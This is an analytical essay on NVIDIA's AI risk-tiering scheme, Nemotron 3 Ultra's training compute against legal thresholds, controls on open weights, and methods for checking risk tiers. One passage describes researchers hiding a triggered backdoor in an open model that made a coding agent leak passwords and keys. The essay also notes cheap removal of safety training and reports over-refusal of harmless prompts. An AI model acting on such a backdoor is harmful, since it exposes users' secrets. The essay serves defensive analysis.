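NVIDIA trained Ultra between December 2025 and April 2026. It has 550 billion parameters but uses about 55 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). It can take in up to a million tokens at once.

In December 2025 NVIDIA suggested that businesses divide work "between frontier-level models and Nemotron", which implies that Nemotron was not frontier-level. By June 2026 it was calling Ultra "frontier-scale", probably referring to the model's size. Judging by the GPT-5 comparison, Ultra did not exceed the best models of June 2026, so NVIDIA could publish its weights without breaking its promise to restrict the weights of frontier models.

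Ultra belongs in MR5, so an independent committee should have approved it, but the main model card includes neither an MR score nor the name of an approving body. NVIDIA refers readers to separate subcards on safety, explainability, bias and privacy, and to a technical report. Listing the tier, the committee and the approval date on the main card would be more useful, because customers look there first.

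The card's benchmark table covers coding, office work, science, following instructions and long documents. It includes none of the tests that Simkin and colleagues suggest for the four hazards. Some of those tests would also be less informative for this model than for others, because NVIDIA lists TruthfulQA, GLUE, MBPP and the ARC reasoning questions among the sources it used to generate training material for Ultra. NVIDIA says it used their training portions, so the model may never have seen the test questions. But a model trained on very similar questions can score better without becoming any less able to mislead people.

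### How Ultra compares with the thresholds in law

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States identify the most powerful models mainly by the amount of computation used in training. For a language model, there is a simple estimate. Each training token takes about six operations per active parameter: two when the model predicts the next token, and four when the software works out how to adjust the parameters. NVIDIA trained Ultra on about 20 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took roughly

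6 × (55 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

| Law | Threshold | Ultra's share |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 66% |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 6.6% |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 10²⁶ | 6.6% |

Under the EU AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Its provider has to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or reach are comparable to those of models above it.

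Ultra is 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations below the EU threshold, close enough for the rest of its training to matter, since the EU also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Synthetic data probably fills very little of that gap. Microsoft's phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, produced one of the larger sets, which consists of 428 billion tokens of rewritten code. At two operations per parameter for each token, generating that set took about 1.2 × 10²² operations, or roughly a thousandth of the threshold.

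Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and software rewards good results, could add more computation. If generating a token and then learning from it takes about eight operations per active parameter, Ultra would need to practise on nearly eight trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations. That is a lot compared with the 20 trillion tokens used in pre-training, so Ultra probably stayed below 10²⁵. NVIDIA could remove the doubt by publishing the total.

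### Whether NVIDIA's criteria beat compute

Simkin and colleagues believe that capability, use and autonomy are together a "more effective proxy for risk" than compute, but they don't test this. The table below uses NVIDIA's own products to examine where it might be true. The compute figures assume one trillion training tokens for CodonFM and 20 trillion for Lightning, the same number as for Ultra. The MR scores are one reading of NVIDIA's entries.

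| Product | Active parameters | Estimated compute | Likely tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodonFM 5B, a biology model for designing treatments | 5 billion | 3 × 10²² | MR3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a small language model | 3 billion | 3.6 × 10²³ | MR5 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | MR5 |

CodonFM supports NVIDIA's claim. On these assumptions, it used less than 1/300 of the compute in the EU threshold, so a rule based on compute would not cover it. An assessor using NVIDIA's criteria would at least notice that it is for healthcare and resembles a model used to discover molecules.

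Another example is Nemotron 3.5 Decision, a model with eight billion parameters that NVIDIA planned to release in mid-December 2026. According to IT之家's *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, it can sort customer-service tickets, choose a tool for an agent, or decide whether a difficult request should go to a larger model or to a person. A mistake in that last task could leave an agent to handle something that needed human judgement. An assessor could find this risk by asking about the model's autonomy, but not by looking at its size.

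The two Nemotron language models support the opposite case. Both get MR5, although Ultra uses about eighteen times as much computation and is likely to be much more capable. If a committee had time to examine only one of them, the tier would not help it choose, but it could use compute to select Ultra.

Compute is also harder to argue about than capability. A company can estimate compute before training starts, and two engineers with the same records should get nearly the same answer. But they could disagree about whether a model has "distinct" or "undefined" capabilities, and a team that wants a quick release has a reason to prefer "distinct".

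But compute becomes a worse guide to a model's abilities as training methods improve. If their efficiency triples every year, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations has the abilities that would have needed 2.7 × 10²⁶ three years earlier. A developer can also transfer abilities from other models. NVIDIA used "strong teacher models" to guide the last stage of Ultra's training, and the estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations excludes the computation used to train those models.

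NVIDIA's criteria are therefore probably a better guide to risk than training compute across its whole catalogue, which includes robots and drug discovery as well as chatbots. But they barely distinguish one general-purpose language model from another, and compute is more useful for that. Testing the finished model for dangerous abilities would be better than either.

### Restricting use after the weights are public

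Simkin and colleagues list many controls for a frontier model, and most of them need NVIDIA to keep control of it:

| Planned control | Effect once people have the weights |
|---|---|
| Limiting the weights to essential staff | None |
| Safeguards on fine-tuning in NeMo Customizer | Users can fine-tune with other software |
| Checking heavy users' identities, limiting requests and blocking misuse | Works only on services that apply these controls |
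| Returning to an earlier version or withdrawing the model | NVIDIA can stop distributing the model, but existing copies still run |
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | Lasts longest, though users can train the model on similar material |

NVIDIA advises Ultra customers not to bypass a safety guardrail unless they replace it with a similar one. This advice will do more to guide honest customers than to stop malicious ones. Hardware is a more practical obstacle, because the compressed version needs at least four of NVIDIA's B200 data-centre chips or eight of its older H100s. Few individuals own that many, but a small company or a well-funded criminal group could rent them.

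Responsibility therefore shifts to whoever runs the model. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide for businesses by the law firm Cooley, lists access controls, monitoring, content safeguards and fixing vulnerabilities among the tasks a company takes on. In return, the company can keep sensitive data on its own computers. A hospital may value that privacy highly and do these tasks well, but someone who wants help with an attack gets the same privacy and can skip the tasks.

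If NVIDIA built a model that met its own definition of a frontier model, it would have to choose between restricting the weights and maintaining its public support for open models. On 24 July 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared a letter in which NVIDIA and 24 other companies and organisations asked the US government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" (reported by ComplexDiscovery). NVIDIA also profits from open models because people who download them need chips to run them. This is a reason for the company to write down now which test results would lead it to keep a model's weights private, though it doesn't show that the company would ignore a danger.

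### The guidance with Microsoft and Model Risk Bench

Markovic (2026) reports in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* that the guidance NVIDIA and Microsoft issued in October 2026 divides the risks of open-weight models into cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias, and divides these into 30 narrower types. The two companies agree with much of the reasoning behind NVIDIA's preliminary assessment. They write that a system's risk depends on the model, the use and the safeguards, as well as on whether the weights are open. They also acknowledge that a provider's safeguards are "no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights.

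NVIDIA and Microsoft also advise checking that a downloaded model is the one its developer published, a step Simkin and colleagues don't cover. Someone may have altered the model after publication, and compressing, merging or fine-tuning a model can weaken its protections without affecting its ordinary performance. The guidance recommends checking a cryptographic signature before testing the model's behavior.

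According to Markovic, researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a small open model, using a public dataset and a rented chip. When the model ran inside a coding agent and encountered a secret trigger, it leaked the project's passwords and keys. Testers who didn't know the trigger could have run thousands of prompts without seeing anything wrong.

On 1 December NVIDIA announced Model Risk Bench, which turns this work into tools. According to IT之家's *助力AI管控* (2026), it combines shared definitions of risks, tests for them and methods for further training. A business tests a model, trains it to correct the weaknesses and tests it again. The network company Cisco contributed tools for checking code, inspecting an agent's use of other software and tracing where a model came from. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is developing monitors with NVIDIA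 that check a model's internal activity for harmful intent.

Scale AI tried this kind of training on two smaller Nemotron models. One of its tests has 500 dangerous prompts and 500 similar-looking harmless ones. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, training cut Nemotron 3.5 Lightning's risk score on the dangerous prompts from 25.8 to 15.3. But its refusal score on the harmless prompts rose from 8.0% to 12.5%, which makes the model less useful to legitimate users.

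Scale AI trained another model, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, to refuse requests to profile people, for example by guessing which job applicants are foreign-born. Refusals rose from 8% to 59%, so the model still failed to refuse about two requests in five. It completed 99.8% of similar lawful tasks. The training used about $186 of computing, which almost any business could afford. Removing safety training can also be cheap, as it was for Llama 2.

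Neither the guidance nor Model Risk Bench assigns an MR score. NVIDIA could still use them to improve its process by running the tests on each finished language model and publishing the results beside the model's tier. Customers would then know which of the 30 risks NVIDIA had examined and which they had to examine themselves.

### Nemotron 4

NVIDIA's next family of models, Nemotron 4, will test the plan again. The Super version is due in early 2027, and Ultra and Lightning will follow. In August 2026, Reuters' *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* cited a report by The Information that the company wanted the family to challenge the best open models in the world. Even if Nemotron 4 does, it could remain behind the best closed models, in which case NVIDIA would still not have a frontier model by its own definition.

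A model with a trillion parameters that uses a tenth of them for each token, as Ultra does, would cross the EU's threshold if it trained on 20 trillion tokens, because its pre-training would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. NVIDIA would then have to assess the model's systemic risks under European law, even though the company's own framework doesn't count it as frontier. The same model would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach the American thresholds of 10²⁶ operations.

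Super is for agents that work on code and office tasks for long periods, so customers are likely to give it considerable autonomy. The partners helping to build the model family include the security companies CrowdStrike, ReversingLabs and Veracode, according to IT之家. Their expertise should help the models find and repair weaknesses in software, but attackers also start by finding weaknesses. Cyber offence is one of the four hazards that Simkin and colleagues named in advance, and NVIDIA could publish a stress test for it before releasing the weights.

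## Checking that the tiers are right and keeping them current

A company has to look deliberately for products whose risk it rated too low, because those products skip the detailed assessment that would expose the mistake. To test how well a scheme sorts products, a reviewer can have two teams rate the same products separately, fully assess some low-tier products, and compare the tiers with later incidents.

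### Rating the same products twice

Double rating is cheap because a preliminary assessment may take only minutes. Both teams work from the same documents and don't see each other's answers. Here is an invented result for 100 products, where each team decides whether a product needs a detailed assessment:

| | Team B: needs one | Team B: doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Team A: needs one | 10 | 8 |
| Team A: doesn't | 7 | 75 |

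The teams agree on 85 of the 100 products, but most of the products are plainly harmless, and two teams that picked at random, at the same rates, would agree about 71% of the time. Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement above chance by the most that agreement could exceed chance. Kappa here is (0.85 − 0.71) ÷ (1 − 0.71) = 0.48. Both teams picked only ten of the 25 products that at least one team picked, so whether one of those 25 gets a detailed assessment depends heavily on who fills in the form.

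Reading the 15 disagreements one by one can also show the company which definition to rewrite, for example if half of them are about whether a product's abilities are "distinct" or "undefined".

Agreement doesn't prove that a rating is right, though. Two teams using NVIDIA's table could both give MR1 to a program that ranks job applicants, because the table doesn't cover what the ranking is used to decide.

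### Sampling the low tiers

To find errors that both teams share, specialists have to fully assess some low-tier products. Suppose a company has 300 products, sends 30 for detailed assessment and leaves 270 in the low tier. If specialists assess a random 30 of those 270 and find nothing dangerous, they can be 95% confident that at most 24 of the 270 are dangerous. With a sample of ten, that limit would be nearly 70, but assessing 30 more products doubles the specialists' workload.

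The company can save effort by stopping each sampled assessment after hazard identification, which is enough to reveal a serious danger that the first stage missed. It can also sample more heavily from MR3, the highest tier for which NVIDIA doesn't require a detailed assessment. Part of the sample should still be random, or the specialists will look only where somebody already suspects a mistake.

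### Learning from incidents

Incidents are the most direct evidence of a sorting error, but their counts are easy to misread when the tiers differ in size. Suppose the same company has ten serious incidents in a year, eight from the 270 low-tier products and two from the 30 others. The rate per product is about 3% in the low tiers and 7% in the high ones, so the first stage did pick out riskier products, even though most of the incidents came from products that skipped the detailed assessment.

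Good safeguards also make it harder to judge the tiers by comparing their incidents. If the detailed assessment works, high-tier products might have no more incidents than low-tier ones, even though the tiers are correct. It is more useful to check whether a detailed assessment would probably have foreseen each low-tier incident.

A company with few incidents of its own can use cases from public records such as the AI Incident Database. Assessors could mix fifty of those cases with fifty products that have no known incidents, then rate them all using only what the developers knew at the design stage. The share of the fifty incident cases that they placed in MR1 to MR3 would give a rough estimate of how often the scheme misses a dangerous product.

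### How people classify real systems

Several studies of the EU's AI Act show that real systems are hard to sort into risk tiers. In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, appliedAI (2023), a German initiative that promotes AI in industry, classified 106 systems that companies use in ordinary departments. It used the drafts of the Act then under negotiation to assess whether each system was AI, whether the Act covered it, whether the Act banned it, and whether it was high-risk.

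| Department | High-risk | Unclear | Low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Accounting and finance | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Marketing and sales | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| All ten departments | 19 (18%) | 42 (40%) | 44 (42%) |

The remaining system was possibly prohibited. The share of high-risk systems could therefore be from 18% to 58%, compared with the European Commission's estimate of 5% to 15%.

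Many of the unclear cases came from undefined terms. In one, software examined images of trains and reported damaged parts to maintenance staff. The software is not part of the train, but missing damage could make a train unsafe, and appliedAI could not tell whether that made the software a "safety component". Other cases were unclear because the descriptions lacked detail. appliedAI expected companies to choose the high-risk class when in doubt, but its discussions with European institutions suggested that most of the 42 unclear cases could be low-risk, so a system's class could depend on who decided.

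The law has changed since then. appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* warns that the 2023 analysis did not consider the final Act's exemption for systems that do only minor work. The database makes such classifications public, so assessors can look up how others classified a similar product. By September 2024 it had grown to 641 systems, according to an appliedAI Institute (2024) guide.

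In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) studied the people who classify AI systems. At a company with more than 100,000 employees, they gave 78 staff an online questionnaire based on the final Act. They watched 11 of them classify systems from their own work and let the other 67 work alone.

Twenty-one of the 67 had difficulty with particular questions. Nine named the same one, which asks whether any of a list of other EU laws covers the product and requires an outside safety check. Among the people observed, several answered the question about banned practices by imagining how somebody might misuse the system, although the question was about its intended use, and this often led to the wrong class. NVIDIA's form could have the same problem, because an assessor who rates an image generator for its intended use may give it a lower score than one who considers that it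 could be used to make fake photographs.

Staff also struggled with systems that had many functions or were still in development. That is another reason for NVIDIA to rate products a second time before release, when their features are settled.

The 67 participants valued having an expert to contact, but only 9% opened the contact details. Perhaps most didn't need help. Some may also have been confidently wrong, which Schnitzer and colleagues can't rule out because they measured difficulty and confidence but not whether the answers were correct.

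### Language models as raters

appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, published in 2026, used language models to classify the products of 628 German AI start-ups. One model collected 2,451 uses of AI from the web. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then classified each use, and the most common answer won. Two human reviewers checked the results, discussed any they doubted and overruled the models where necessary. Each start-up got the class of its riskiest product.

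The reviewers could not settle on a class for 69 start-ups. The results for the other 559 were:

| Final class | Models: high-risk | Models: transparency duties | Models: low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 0 | 0 |
| Transparency duties | 6 | 140 | 1 |
| Low-risk | 49 | 2 | 219 |

Start-ups with transparency duties have to tell users, for example, that they are talking to a machine. The models matched the final class in 501 cases, or 89.6%, and nearly all their errors overstated the risk. Used as a first stage, they would have flagged 197 start-ups for closer examination, including all 142 that the reviewers considered high-risk.

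That is an impressive result for a screening tool, but it probably overstates how well the models did. The reviewers saw each model's answer and reasons before they decided, so a plausible wrong answer could have persuaded them too. The researchers also rewrote the instructions when the models got certain types of product wrong, so they partly tested the models on cases they had used for tuning. Current models are much better than the ones tested, though.

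Rating a start-up by its riskiest product also makes over-rating more likely. The start-ups had about four products each. If the models wrongly rated 3.5% of individual products as high-risk, and errors on different products were independent, they would over-rate about 13% of start-ups, which matches the share they over-rated among start-ups that were not high-risk.

When the reviewers couldn't classify a system, it was often because they lacked one fact. For example, they couldn't tell whether a motion-capture system for sports clubs and clinics could also identify people. Software that plans staff shifts may be low-risk if it uses the expected number of customers, but can easily become high-risk if it uses employees' characteristics. A company could resolve many such cases by adding a question to its form.

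The appliedAI Institute doesn't report how often its two reviewers disagreed, and neither of the other studies had people rate the same systems independently. The three studies show that many systems are hard to classify, but none gives an agreement rate for the Act or for NVIDIA's table.

A company could measure that rate with little work by having a language model rate all 300 products from their design documents and asking a specialist to review every case where the model and the human assessor disagree. If five models vote on each rating, they may all misread an ambiguous term in the same way, so their votes are not independent. The institute's tool settled ties in favour of the lower class, but a company using a model to catch under-rated products should settle them in favour of the higher one.

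### Outside ratings of the companies' rules

Outsiders rarely have access to a company's tiers, so they rate its published rules instead. In the evaluation mentioned earlier, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores range from 0%, when the document doesn't mention a practice, to 100%, when it meets the highest possible standard. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two more checked it for consistency.

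| Part of the framework | NVIDIA | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 14% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 11% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Treating risks | 14% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Governance | 23% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| Overall | 16% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |

Cohere had the lowest overall score, 8%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could improve substantially by adopting practices already in use.

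NVIDIA did best on risk culture. It scored 75%, the highest of the twelve, for making risk part of engineers' daily work through interviews, training and safety drills. It also scored well for its repository of hazards. Stelling and colleagues marked it down for having no internal or external audits, using little outside expertise, and not explaining how its testers would draw out a model's full abilities.

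SaferAI, the French non-profit where they did this work, had already published ratings on 65 criteria in July 2025. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported SaferAI's conclusion that even companies that advertise their commitment to safety, such as Anthropic, were far from having strong practices.

These percentages look more exact than they are. Stelling and colleagues list both a "robust risk modeling methodology" among NVIDIA's strengths and "lacking risk modeling" among its weaknesses. They acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, and they publish their reasons so that readers can disagree. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

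Other raters rank the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the AI Lab Watch project gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The scores differ partly because AI Lab Watch also considers evidence outside the frameworks, such as published safety research. A framework score measures what a company has promised in writing, so a detailed document will score well even if nobody follows it, and careful engineering won't make up for a vague one.

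NVIDIA could also reasonably object that the criteria suit it less well than Anthropic or OpenAI. Companies earn credit for covering weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape control, which are hardly relevant to a detector that counts stock. None of the criteria measures whether a company with hundreds of narrow products sorts those products correctly, which is the main purpose of NVIDIA's first stage. NVIDIA's results fit this objection, since it beat the median only on governance, the part that depends least on what a company builds.

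The objection accounts for only some of the low score. Audits, outside checks and a stated limit on acceptable risk are as useful for a surgical detector as for a chatbot. NVIDIA also published the document as its framework for frontier AI, and has since released Nemotron 3 Ultra, a general-purpose model to which most of the criteria apply.

### When to assess a product again

Even a correct tier can become wrong. Simkin and colleagues have NVIDIA's teams review risk assessments periodically and repeat them when certain thresholds are met. The shop-door controller could reach those thresholds in several ways:

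| Reason to reassess | Example | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Changed use | A hospital installs the controller | The use rating and the people affected |
| Modified component | The supplier replaces the detector | Results in every type of lighting and crowd |
| New operating conditions | The shop starts dimming its lights in the evening | The operational design domain |
| Severe or frequent hazard | Customers need the push bar every day to get out | The frequency rating and the controls |
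| Maturing technology | The detector can now recognise faces | The capability rating |

If the new assessment raises the MR score, the team has to meet the requirements of the higher tier before it releases the latest version. In NVIDIA's example of a move from transportation to defence, the product might be a detector that finds vehicles in images from traffic cameras and shows them to an operator:

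| | Traffic control | Army |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | MR1, object detection | MR1, object detection |
| Use | MR3, transportation | MR4, defence |
| Autonomy | MR1, inference API | MR1, inference API |
| Tier | MR3 | MR4 |
| Work required | Documented safeguards and test results, with periodic reviews | A completed detailed assessment |
| Who approves | Nobody named | The business unit's leader |

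Even if the code is identical, the team would have a lot to examine in the detailed assessment. The team tested the detector on footage of paved roads, filmed from poles. The army wants to use it from a drone, over rough ground, where some vehicles are under camouflage nets. The old test results are weak evidence of how it would perform in those conditions. The detector could also label an ambulance as a military truck, a new hazard that the team has to score and find controls for before the leader can approve the release.

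The rule works because the team knows about the new customer and has a release to hold back. If an army downloads the traffic version without telling the team, they won't know and will have no release to hold back.

Danger can also increase without changing the score. For instance, a detector that moves from a hospital's laundry to its operating theatre stays at MR3. The team should therefore list the hazards again whenever the use changes, even if the tier stays the same.

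Simkin and colleagues don't say how large a modification has to be to count as "significant", or how often the periodic reviews take place. Other companies are more exact. The South Korean company Naver evaluates its models every three months or when performance increases sixfold, according to Stelling and colleagues. NVIDIA would need different numbers for different products, but it could require a new rating whenever a team replaces the underlying model, adds a tool or removes an approval step. It should compare each version with the last one it fully assessed, as Anthropic did under its 2025 policy.

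Growth in sales should also trigger a reassessment, because otherwise customers will be the first to discover that a rare hazard has become frequent. A fault that locks the door of one shop once in ten years might never be noticed. If the retailer installs the controller in 500 shops, the same fault occurs about once a week.

### Signs that a scheme is failing

NVIDIA should expect a cluster of products at MR3, since it sells to carmakers, robot makers and hospitals, and all of those uses are MR3. The cluster could still be a warning sign, because engineers have a reason to prefer MR3 to MR4.

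The direction of the errors can show whether assessors favour the lower tier. An independent team can re-rate 60 products from MR3 and 60 from MR4 without seeing the original scores. If it moves six from each tier into the other, the entries are probably just ambiguous. If it moves 15 up from MR3 and only two down from MR4, the original assessors were probably leaning towards the lower tier. Draft forms can provide similar evidence, especially if scores often drop from MR4 to MR3 shortly before a launch.

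A score may drop for a legitimate reason, such as a redesign that removed a risky feature. The reviewer should be able to point to what changed in the product. If only the wording changed, for instance from "general assistant" to "text generation", the old score was probably right.

Stale tiers are easier to find, because the reviewer can compare the model version on the risk form with the version customers are using. A customer-service program might have been rated MR2 when it ran on a small model that could only draft replies. After an update, it runs on a general-purpose model that can look up orders and issue refunds, but the form still lists it as MR2. A company can easily track the share of products whose live version doesn't match the form, and software can calculate it every night.

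A reviewer should also be suspicious if a company's assessors have rated hundreds of products and never marked one "unclear", because they are probably guessing. appliedAI could not clearly classify 40% of its systems in 2023, and the later study of start-ups left 11% unclassified.

An ordinary audit can miss all of this. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had an outside firm review only its compliance with procedures, about once a year. An auditor doing a similar review of NVIDIA could confirm that every product has a form and that a leader has signed for every MR4 product, without noticing that some MR3 products belong in MR4. To catch such errors, the auditor would have to rate a sample of products independently.

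Tools that customers add are the hardest change to detect, because it happens outside the company. The operator of a web service may be able to see it in the requests, for example when a customer starts including descriptions of tools the model can call. A sudden rise in long, automated sessions at night is another clue that someone has built an agent. The operator can then ask the customer what the agent is allowed to do, and limit its access until somebody has assessed the model and tools together.

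When customers download a model's weights, the developer has no requests to inspect, but it can still read public code that uses the model, look at customers' support questions, and ask its largest customers once a year which tools they have connected. If many of them have given the model access to email and payment systems, an autonomy rating of MR1 no longer matches how people use it, and the developer should assess the next version with those tools attached.
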